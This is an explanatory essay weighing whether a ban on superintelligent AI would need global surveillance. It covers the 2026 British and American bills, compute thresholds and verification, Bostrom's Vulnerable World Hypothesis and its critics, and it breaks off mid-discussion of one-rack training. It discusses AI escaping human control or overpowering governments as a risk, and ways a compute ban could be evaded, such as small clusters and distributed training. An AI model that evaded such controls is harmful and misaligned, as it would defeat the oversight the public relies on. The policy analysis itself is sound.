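# Would Enforcing a Ban on Superintelligent AI Require Global Surveillance and Centralized Power?

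## The proposed ban and the objection to it

Superintelligence means AI that substantially exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, though some of the largest AI companies are openly trying to. Some scientists, campaigners and legislators think that people could not control such a system and that it might wipe out humanity. They want a legally binding, internationally enforced ban on developing it anywhere until agreed conditions are met.

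Critics have objected to the proposed ban on political grounds since at least 2023. They say that enforcing it would require someone to watch every large computer and all AI research in the world, and that whoever held that power could become a tyrant whom nobody could remove.

### How a ban would work

Developers train a model by feeding it huge amounts of data while computers adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Training and inference both require compute, the computing power that specialized AI chips supply. Engineers measure compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

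Advocates look to compute for enforcement because large-scale training happens in large, power-hungry buildings full of hardware that only a few firms can make. One of the American bills described below would, in general, cover any model whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, so a single chip would need about three centuries to train such a model. Ten thousand of them would need about twelve days, or longer in practice because chips seldom run at full speed. Analysts often count mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that would give the same performance.

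Andrea Miotti, founder of the nonprofit ControlAI and one of the most active campaigners for a ban, argued in the online magazine Persuasion that a ban could be enforced because advanced AI depends on a few chip suppliers and on data centers that are hard to hide. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and most of the leading designs come from Nvidia. The data centers use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists tracked the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using freely available images. States that joined an agreement could keep track of chips and buildings, and could respond to violations with export controls or sanctions. Such checking is called verification, which covers the methods by which one party to an agreement gains justified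 confidence that the others are complying.

Miotti also conceded that as algorithms improve and chips get smaller and more efficient, the resources needed for superintelligence might within a few years become too small for anyone to monitor. He sees this as a reason to hurry. Even if all new training stopped, users could still get better results from existing models by letting them compute for longer, which cheaper hardware makes easier.

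### The statement of 2025 and the bills of 2026

In October 2025 an open letter called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, national security adviser under Barack Obama, among the letter's signatories. The bills that followed in Britain and the United States had to be more specific about enforcement than a letter needs to be, so they are the best evidence of what advocates would ask governments to do.

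ControlAI drafted the British bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security because it is able to neutralize or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked toward such a system could go to prison for life.

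The monitoring provisions deal mostly with suppliers. Companies that provide a significant share of the country's AI compute would keep a register of their customers, recording how much each one used and, as far as the company knew, for what purpose. Suppliers of any size would have to report any customer they suspected of breaking the law. Inspectors could enter business premises and test AI systems there, but could not enter private homes under this power. Officials could use what they learned only to carry out or enforce the act. The draft would also make it a crime to pursue automated AI research and development, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI without a person approving each stage. It would oblige the government to seek a worldwide treaty with verification and inspection.

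The government declined to support the bill. On the day the bill was introduced, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were still exploring narrower measures on national security. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change course. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November, but according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much further. Sobel seems to have expected this, and said he hoped to compel ministers to face the threat and to put AI safety on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

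The American legislation goes further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press, 2026). Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies to the pause, and the department's secretary would adjust it every year.

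What such a law would ban depends on how it defines superintelligence, and the sponsors' wording has varied. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, so a machine only as capable as people would be illegal. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the proposal as introduced sets a somewhat higher bar, covering AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields or that can act in ways that could destroy or disempower humanity.

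Sanders introduced the Senate bill on 23 September and Casar the House bill a day later. Both went to committee, and neither has become law. Their prospects improved in November, when Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, by the count in Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Sixty senators would still have to agree to end debate. President Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Sanders intends to reintroduce the legislation in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

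Some people who worry about superintelligence oppose a ban. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, but he called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. One of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Casar replied the same day that AI too powerful for humans to control had to be banned.

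### The objection in five premises

Critics seldom set the argument out in full. It has five premises.

1. A ban works only if it covers nearly everyone.
2. Covering nearly everyone requires monitoring all large computers and all AI research.
3. Monitoring on that scale requires concentrated power.
4. Whoever holds that power would abuse it, or the power would become permanent.
5. The resulting harm rivals the harm that the ban averts.

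Advocates largely accept that a ban needs wide coverage. Sen. Bernie Sanders wants one "at home and around the world", according to a press release from his office, and Miotti argues that superintelligence built anywhere threatens every country. Critics agree that coverage must be wide, because if only a few Western countries stopped, their least cautious researchers could move abroad or rent foreign hardware over the internet, while other governments courted the investment. But critics doubt that enough governments would ever sign, since a holdout could gain wealth and military strength. Miotti thinks a coalition of strong states could deter the holdouts.

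The claim about monitoring covers both watching large computers and policing restricted research, meaning research that an agreement would forbid because it advances AI toward superintelligence or undermines verification. Miotti's points about lithography machines and satellite pictures apply to the computers, which are physical objects, but much less to the research. A discovery may need only a few people and a modest computer. ControlAI's draft deals with research mainly as ordinary criminal law does, by making some of it an offense, protecting whistleblowers and offering leniency to those who report themselves. That would be enough if society could survive an occasional undetected violation. If a single violation could be fatal, there would be much more pressure to catch people beforehand, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued on such grounds that some technologies might call for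 surveillance of everyone.

Advocates respond to the concern about concentrated power by saying that states would enforce the ban themselves. Miotti wrote that an international ban "does not mean a global regulator", and a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank, proposed that Britain first prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition for a global ban. This answers the fear of a single world authority better than the fear of stronger national ones. Under ControlAI's draft, the home secretary could order a company to stop using its computers for up to six months if its system seemed to be approaching a dangerous level, even if the company had broken no rule. The home secretary could renew the order after giving Parliament a statement of reasons. The American department could have AI systems disconnected from the internet or rendered inoperative, according to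 Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. These are considerable powers, though governments already hold comparable ones over drugs and aircraft.

The last two premises are forecasts, and the 2026 bills can do little to settle them. A clause that limits the use of information protects people only while legislators keep it in place and courts enforce it. The comparison of harms depends on how likely each outcome is as well as how bad it would be. Someone could think permanent tyranny as bad as extinction and still favor a ban, if it made extinction much less likely and tyranny only slightly more likely.

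The argument's conclusion depends on all five premises, so it is less certain than any one of them. If a reader gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent. Even a one-in-three chance of a harm as grave as the one the ban is meant to prevent would be reason enough for its advocates to look for another policy.

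### Monitoring, surveillance, world government and totalitarianism

Much of the argument's force comes from sliding between four things that have existed, or could exist, separately.

Facility monitoring means watching places, machines and supplies, such as data centers and chip factories. For decades, international inspectors have checked the nuclear material at Japan's civilian plants without anyone reading Japanese citizens' letters to do so. The distinction between monitoring facilities and monitoring people can be unclear, however. A British register of compute customers would be a record about machines, but it would also name any individual who rented enough of them.

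Personal surveillance means watching what individuals do, say, read or write. It does not require a world government. East Germany, a country of about 16 million people with no authority over its western neighbors, practiced it as thoroughly as almost any state in history, through a secret police with a vast network of informants.

A world government would be a single authority able to impose its decisions on every state, unlike a treaty, which states carry out themselves. None has ever existed, and the nearest example is a federation. The United States federal government can enforce its laws in all fifty states, with troops if necessary, and Americans can still vote their leaders out. The comparison is imperfect because Americans who dislike their government can leave and foreign rivals limit what it can do, and neither would be true under a world government.

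Totalitarianism is rule that tries to control the whole of public and private life. It can be brief. The Khmer Rouge imposed an extreme version on Cambodia in 1975 and lost power in less than four years, when Vietnam invaded. Critics of a ban most fear totalitarian lock-in, an order so stable that it lasts for a very long time or forever. Judging by Cambodia, one condition for lock-in is that no foreign army is left to intervene.

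### The dispute over whether anyone proposes global surveillance

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the objection in 2023, during an online debate about pausing AI. She doubted that governments could ever establish a global pause that achieved what its supporters wanted. She also thought that even a successful pause would do more harm than good, because the global institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny too much. Most of her essay gave other reasons to oppose a pause, chiefly that researchers learn to make AI behave as intended by testing their ideas on capable models, and that a pause could end in a sudden, dangerous jump in what AI can do. She referred readers to Matthew Barnett, who had written that a pause might never end, for the danger of tyranny. The economist Robin Hanson has made a related criticism of world government.

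Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, responded to the general accusation that year by writing in a heading that no one was actually proposing a global surveillance state. A commenter replied by quoting someone who worked in AI policy and saw no plausible solution, once AI could match people at most intellectual work, without global surveillance or globally centralized power. Calling such measures unavoidable is not quite the same as proposing them, but a reader of that remark could reasonably worry, and Mowshowitz's heading did not show that a milder system would work.

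The commenter had more substantial reasons to doubt that monitoring would protect privacy. Mowshowitz had cited a design by the researcher Yonadav Shavit for checking training without exposing private information, but Shavit presented it as a list of open problems and warned that its guarantees might have to be weakened if some couldn't be solved. Watching data centers would fail if developers learned to train large models on scattered machines linked by the internet. The commenter expected monitoring to grow more invasive in that case, and doubted that governments would choose the most private design even if engineers perfected it.

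The bills of 2026 support Mowshowitz on the literal question of surveillance. They call for registers, licenses and inspections, and the British draft keeps inspectors out of people's homes. But the commenter's argument was about what such a system would become, and the text of a bill is weak evidence of that. The commenter also worried that if AI comes to do most of the thinking that matters, a government that decides which systems may exist will control the most important resource on earth. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, Tom's Guide reported, companies would need official authorization to develop or distribute qualifying advanced models. An American department would then hold roughly the kind of power the commenter described, and could exercise it without global surveillance.

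## Bostrom's argument that some technologies call for total surveillance

Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, made the best-known case for watching everyone to save civilization. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he asked what societies would have to do if somebody invented a technology too dangerous for ordinary policing and diplomacy to contain. Few of his examples involve AI. Critics of a ban on superintelligence worry about his argument because it seems to lead from a plausible claim about technology to a global police state.

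### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

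Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that one fact about physics were different. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Lord Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery.

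Szilard has no good options in that world. If he asks other physicists to stop publishing and won't explain why, few will listen, and if he does explain, he spreads the secret. Even if President Roosevelt agreed to ban nuclear physics, the students expelled from the field would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. Scientists abroad would discover the method independently. The government could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. After a few cities were destroyed, Bostrom expects governments to resort to paid informants, raids on homes, constant digital monitoring and on-the-spot executions for possessing banned materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario, because in the pessimistic one societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

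### The hypothesis and its terms

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom states it more exactly as the hypothesis that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make civilization's devastation "extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

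By this he means a world order like the present one, with three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing, which means stopping individuals or small groups before they carry out a forbidden act. No state can make illegal acts virtually impossible, even acts that more than 99 percent of its people strongly oppose. Every state forbids murder, for example, and murders still happen.
- Limited capacity for global governance. States have no reliable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.
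- Diverse motives. Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people, which as a share of humanity is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world GDP by 15 percent at most. Bostrom deliberately set the threshold below extinction to pick out disasters bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He thinks that even people who distrust government would accept far more surveillance if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction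 of whole regions.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and does not try to prove it, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

The right remedy depends on how the devastation would come about, so Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

Type 1 is the "easy nukes" case, in which individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. The more damage a single attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, civilization would probably collapse within a few years. This could happen even if very few people wanted it, since one person in a million is about 8,000 people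 worldwide.

In Type 2a, powerful actors have an incentive to do the damage. During the Cold War, both superpowers kept nuclear missiles on submarines that the other side couldn't reliably find, so neither could expect to win by shooting first. Bostrom imagines a world where submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. The side that struck first would have come through relatively unharmed, and mutual fear could have led ordinary governments into total war. In a footnote, he mentions a race to build superintelligence as a possible real example.

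In Type 2b, a great many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons such as money or convenience. Bostrom's example is a planet whose climate is so sensitive to carbon dioxide that it warms by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius rather than about three.

Type 0 is devastation by honest mistake. Even if the people in charge cooperated perfectly, they would go ahead because they had misjudged the risk. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield six megatons, but it yielded fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. About a decade earlier, physicists had calculated that an atomic explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Life on Earth would have ended in 1945 if the atmosphere had been flammable and they had made a similar error.

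### Why milder remedies fall short

Bostrom rejects giving up technological progress as a whole. He defines technology so broadly that stopping it would mean stopping nearly all inventive activity everywhere, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does not object in the same way to giving up particular technologies. For instance, he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because it could make bombs easier to build. He generally favors slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, though he cautions that this would only delay the danger if nobody ever finds a good defense. A ban on superintelligence would restrict one technology, so his objections to giving up technological progress as a whole do not apply to it.

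Bostrom also doubts that changing people's motives would help much. With some Type 1 dangers, a single remaining attacker would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Even halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people, a billion or everyone. If the number of attackers required could plausibly lie anywhere in a 10,000-fold range, halving the number available covers only about 7.5 percent of that range on a logarithmic scale. Persuasion looks more promising for Type 2a, where only a handful of governments might need to trust each other more. For Type 2b, Bostrom guesses that half the world's people would take a harmful action if it saved them as little as 1 percent of their income.

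Restricting materials works well when they are scarce, as enriched uranium is. It fails when they are everywhere before anyone learns of the danger, as glass and batteries are in the thought experiment. Miotti and other advocates of the proposed ban are counting on advanced AI chips being more like uranium than like glass. Secrecy is at best temporary, because other people can make the same discovery, and punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die.

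Bostrom arrives by elimination at extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. The policing mainly addresses Type 1. It is unnecessary for most pollution, since dangerous emissions take time to build up and governments can penalize polluters afterward. It does little about Type 2a, where the government itself is the danger, and could make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Global governance could prevent a first strike by having every nuclear weapon dismantled and sending inspectors wherever necessary to make sure nobody built new ones.

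Some dangers would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others, even if it declined because its constitution protected privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters terrorists. Effective global governance could force it to comply. He adds that a superpower dominant enough to impose emergency measures on every other country would in theory be sufficient, and that his hypothesis doesn't require the means to be fully legitimate.

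### The High-tech Panopticon

Jeremy Bentham's panopticon was a design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon extends the idea to everyone. Each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones and continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. It forwards suspicious footage to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most rooms and vehicles.

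The system has some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, while people and machines watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom says in a note that he deliberately chose the tags' Orwellian name as a reminder of the full range of ways someone could use them. He also sketches milder versions. In one, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. In another, the software shows anonymized footage to 100 randomly chosen citizens and alerts the authorities only if at least ten think it needs investigating.

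Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of global GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, it would have cost almost $1.1 trillion, which was slightly over 1 percent of GDP at market exchange rates and under 1 percent after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. Governments spent nearly twice that amount on their armed forces that year. The exact percentage matters little, because the $140 is a supposition about how far the cost of cameras, storage and computing might fall. Bostrom thinks the system might even pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

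Bostrom doubts that governments could safely wait for a specific danger to appear before building a surveillance system. Construction would take years, but the authorities might have only days or hours to act if a blogger explained how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon. The Cold War also gives little reason to expect last-minute cooperation, since decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament even though everyone understood the threat of nuclear annihilation. One option he considers is to build the means of surveillance in advance and leave them mostly unused.

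### Whether Bostrom advocates surveillance

Bostrom recognizes that a surveillance system would be dangerous even if nobody intended to use it, a problem he calls "turnkey totalitarianism." He quotes the privacy analyst Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in homes that officials could activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the rule for years, but a later government that didn't would still have the cameras. Bostrom also warns that despots could use such tools to protect themselves from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

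Bostrom suggests "structured transparency" as one safeguard. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a legitimate decision. Cryptography might make such a system effective and still fairly hard to misuse. Bostrom is cautious about whether anyone would achieve this in practice. Somebody could subvert the project while building it, flaws might appear only after a period of normal use, and others might copy the system without its democratic safeguards. But a careful project begun in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism if it forestalled a worse one begun in a crisis. Bostrom adds that even an increase in that risk might be worth accepting.

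Bostrom suggests that one might begin with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely. His examples, mostly from biology, include tracking key materials and equipment, checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff, and having a few closely watched companies synthesize DNA for customers instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. Most of these measures are closer to monitoring facilities than to surveilling individuals, and the British bill's register of compute customers takes a similar approach. Bostrom cautions that partial measures cover only some dangers and might not work for long.

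Bostrom gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. He says he has written almost nothing about their downsides because people already know them well, and that a full judgment would have to take them into account.

Some readers regard him as an advocate anyway. In the peer-reviewed commentary *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) described his paper as the most dramatic sign yet that an uncritical embrace of security thinking could lead to surveillance of the whole planet. Readers who take this view can point to the policy implications listed at the top of Bostrom's article, where he wrote that dealing with Type 1 inventions in general "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". In his conclusion, he also invites people with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes in those areas may be the only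 general protection. A policymaker could easily take this as a recommendation.

Other readers think this ignores the conditions Bostrom attached. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, defended him against Hobson and Corry on this point in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, although he disagreed with Bostrom about policy. He wrote that Bostrom's measures become more repressive only in proportion to the threat, so something like the Panopticon would be necessary only if the world turned out to be unlucky enough.

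The text supports Ćirković's reading of Bostrom. Bostrom wrote that the hypothesis gives people a reason to favor surveillance, but one only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable. That condition is less reassuring given his point that a government may have to build the system before anyone has seen the danger. The government would then be acting on a suspicion, and governments have often exaggerated such suspicions.

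### Whether small groups are becoming more dangerous

Robin Hanson responded to an early version of the paper in November 2018, in a blog post named after it, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He noted that many people in the technology industry believed small groups were becoming able to do more and more damage with weapons, germs or computer hacking, but said he had not yet seen data showing such a trend. He cited Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who had compared weapons by an index of lethality. Nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

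These figures give some reason to think that Type 1 inventions are rare, because centuries of work on weapons have not produced one. They are weak evidence about whether the next invention will be one. In Bostrom's imaginary 1933, the same data would have looked just as reassuring on the day before Szilard's walk.

Hanson also objected to Bostrom's method. Lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law", and he thought that policy based on extreme, improbable scenarios could go wrong in the same way. Such scenarios can support less government as well as more, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other. He wanted scholars to look for unfamiliar dangers of strong governance as diligently as Bostrom had looked for unfamiliar benefits. Bostrom can fairly reply that he never claimed to give a full assessment, but his paper makes a vivid case for surveillance and lists its drawbacks only briefly.

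*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises two further doubts: few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and it isn't obvious that technological development must continue. The first doubt does little to weaken the hypothesis if a few attackers are enough. The second is more relevant to the debate about AI, because the hypothesis applies only if development continues. People who want to ban a dangerous technology are trying to stop development in one field so that nobody has to work out how to police the result.

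### Whether protective inventions would arrive in time

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok argued that faster progress would be safer than surveillance. Some inventions, which Tabarrok called antidotes, cancel the danger of others. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or engineered immunity could defeat a pathogen, and stronger buildings or more scattered settlements could reduce the damage from easily made nuclear bombs. If every black ball has an antidote, drawing several balls at once makes it more likely that the antidote comes out before the danger or with it. Drawing them faster shortens any period in which people are exposed.

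This argument relies heavily on antidotes existing. Tabarrok inferred that they do from the enormous number of harmless inventions for every possible black ball, but a million useful inventions may include none that stops a particular weapon. Discovering a defense is also much easier than deploying it, since a vaccine has to reach billions of people, while an attacker has to release a pathogen only once. Defining an antidote as something powerful and cheap enough to work in time would make it much harder to believe that every danger has one.

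Tabarrok was more persuasive about the side effects of bans. He wrote that if governments outlawed laser enrichment of uranium, companies such as GE and Hitachi would stop using it for nuclear power, but North Korea and Iran might not. The ban could then hold back peaceful uses more than military ones. Stronger enforcement against those countries would reduce this problem but require more of the power that Tabarrok feared.

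### Whether the surveillance state would be worse

Several critics think that a state capable of running the Panopticon would be at least as dangerous as the inventions it was meant to stop. Tabarrok expected such a state to put its own survival first, because it could prevent disasters only while it stayed in power. It would suppress dissent, and if at least 15 percent of humanity resisted, as he thought likely, the repression alone could reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation. It would also hold back economic growth, since new wealth creates rivals, and it would need powerful weapons and AI of its own. Being able to prevent catastrophes would not give its rulers a reason to do so. Most governments today, for example, still subsidize farming that damages the environment, though they could stop.

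In *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, Max Borders made a libertarian version of the argument. He wrote that states have killed far more people than individuals or companies have, and that politics tends to select arrogant and sociopathic leaders. To show that regulators can be dangerous, he cited Covid-19, which he thought had plausibly come from research in Wuhan that American officials helped to fund. The origin of the virus remains disputed, so this example is weak evidence.

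His historical comparison is stronger, but it draws on a period when individuals could not destroy cities. If easy nuclear bombs existed, we could no longer use past killings to judge whether to fear governments or neighbors more. Until there is good evidence of such a weapon, the record supports Borders. Bostrom had also considered murderous governments, though mostly in a footnote. He classed them as a special case of Type 2a and imagined an AI police force that could put down any resistance. He thought rulers with such a force would often have less reason to kill their people, since they could stay in power without doing so.

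Ćirković suspected that surveillance would create some of the enemies it was meant to catch. He called this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposed that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. More surveillance could therefore lead to creeping totalitarianism, which could radicalize more people and prompt still more surveillance.

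The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for the size of its effect. If, as Bostrom reasons, halving the number of would-be attackers hardly reduces the risk, then doubling the number hardly increases it. Repression would have to multiply them many times over to make much difference. Ćirković's preferred alternative was to map possible technologies in advance so that researchers could avoid the black balls. Such a map would help people who wanted to ban dangerous research before it spread, but it would also help terrorists. Bostrom had already noted that assessing risks can increase them by spreading dangerous information.

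Hobson and Corry asked who would get to speak for humanity. They were responding mainly to *Existential security*, an article in the same journal by the political scientist Nathan Sears (2020), which argued that governments should treat threats to human survival as a matter of security and protect humankind rather than the nation. Hobson and Corry replied that calling something a threat to survival helps to justify exceptional measures. A threat is direct and close, while a risk may be distant and uncertain, so treating every risk as a threat could extend emergency powers almost without limit. In a world of unequal states, they feared, a "global security elite" would exercise those powers in humanity's name. They did not explain how else anyone would stop a Type 1 attack. Their warning applies more strongly to a permanent state of emergency than to a treaty that names a few technologies and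 the specific places inspectors may visit.

Even Tabarrok accepted the case for measures short of the Panopticon. He acknowledged that agreements and monitoring had restrained nuclear weapons technology, and thought somewhat more international policing might restrain the most obvious technological dangers without an overbearing global state. He was less hopeful about AI, expecting governments to promote military uses or protect large technology companies from competition.

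## Which kind of danger superintelligence would be

Bostrom proposed watching everyone as a remedy for Type 1 dangers, which individuals or small groups could cause. If anyone with an ordinary computer could build superintelligence, it would be a Type 1 danger, and his argument for monitoring individuals would apply. If only a few governments and companies could build it, it would be a Type 2a danger, in which powerful actors have incentives to do something disastrous.

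Bostrom puts AI in Type 2a. His footnote on superintelligence describes a race in which the leading developer must either launch its AI before it is safe or give up its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. Such a race could end in catastrophe even if no developer wants one.

He found it "less clear how domestic surveillance could help" with Type 2a dangers, though he allowed that it might make arms treaties easier to verify. A government that knew everything its citizens did would still have rivals abroad. His remedy was strong global governance, which would need power only over matters that could devastate civilization and could let states disagree about everything else.

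Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of a similar trap, in which a country racing for superintelligence could be overtaken, start a war, or lose control of what it builds. War could start much as in Bostrom's example of the trackable submarines, if advanced AI located an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers and made a first strike seem safe. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such tracking, but Rendall and colleagues point out that even a groundless fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares the only nation with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and warns that some leaders might act preventively against a rival close to getting it. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is racing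 for superintelligence yet, so governments may still be able to avoid the worst of these dangers.

### The number of builders and the visibility of their inputs

Which kind of danger superintelligence would be depends on how many actors could build it and how easily others could see the things needed to build it.

The number of potential builders matters because each one is another chance for a ban to fail. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance per year of breaking the ban and succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is then about 10 percent with ten builders and over 99.99 percent with a thousand.

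Inspectors can watch equipment instead of people if the equipment is rare and hard to hide. Expensive equipment also usually limits the number of builders, but a government could still build a large data center in secret. Other governments would then have to spy on that government, and reading their own citizens' messages would not help them much.

Even when inspectors can see the equipment, they learn only part of what they want to know. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed limits on the compute used in training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants a ban. In a post explaining the limits,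 MIRI wrote that developers can learn a model's abilities only after training it, when it may be too late, and that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take.

### A training run on tens of thousands of chips

According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100, for 90 to 100 days. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated that one site in Indiana had the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, cost $35 billion and could draw about 1.1 gigawatts.

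If superintelligence required hardware on this scale, governments would have to watch chip manufacturers, the owners and biggest customers of large data centers, and one another. They would also want to hear from employees who suspected their company was cheating. They would have no reason to look inside anyone's home. This is clearly a Type 2a danger, and domestic policing would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They expected the next developer to catch up within a couple of years if both countries stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere.

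The possible builders of superintelligence include more than the few famous AI companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concluded that most AI compute probably sits outside the leading developers, so some other owners of data centers could join them if they chose. The number of possible builders is also growing. By Epoch AI's count, the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations appeared in February 2025, and on current trends there would be about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Some companies will make several of those models, so there will be fewer builders than models, and a government could still list them all.

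### A training run on one rack

Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would fill only part of a rack, a server cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator. MIRI calculated that 16 H100s would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most its treaty would allow for any training run. It also admitted that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find a cluster that small.

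If one rack of advanced chips were enough to build superintelligence, the possible builders would include universities, medium-sized companies, well-funded criminals and rich hobbyists. Governments would have to record every sale of these chips, trace them through any resale, and inspect ordinary offices. They would also have to check what customers did with rented machines, which could reveal a lot about individual engineers. Inspectors could leave most people alone because they would have no such hardware.

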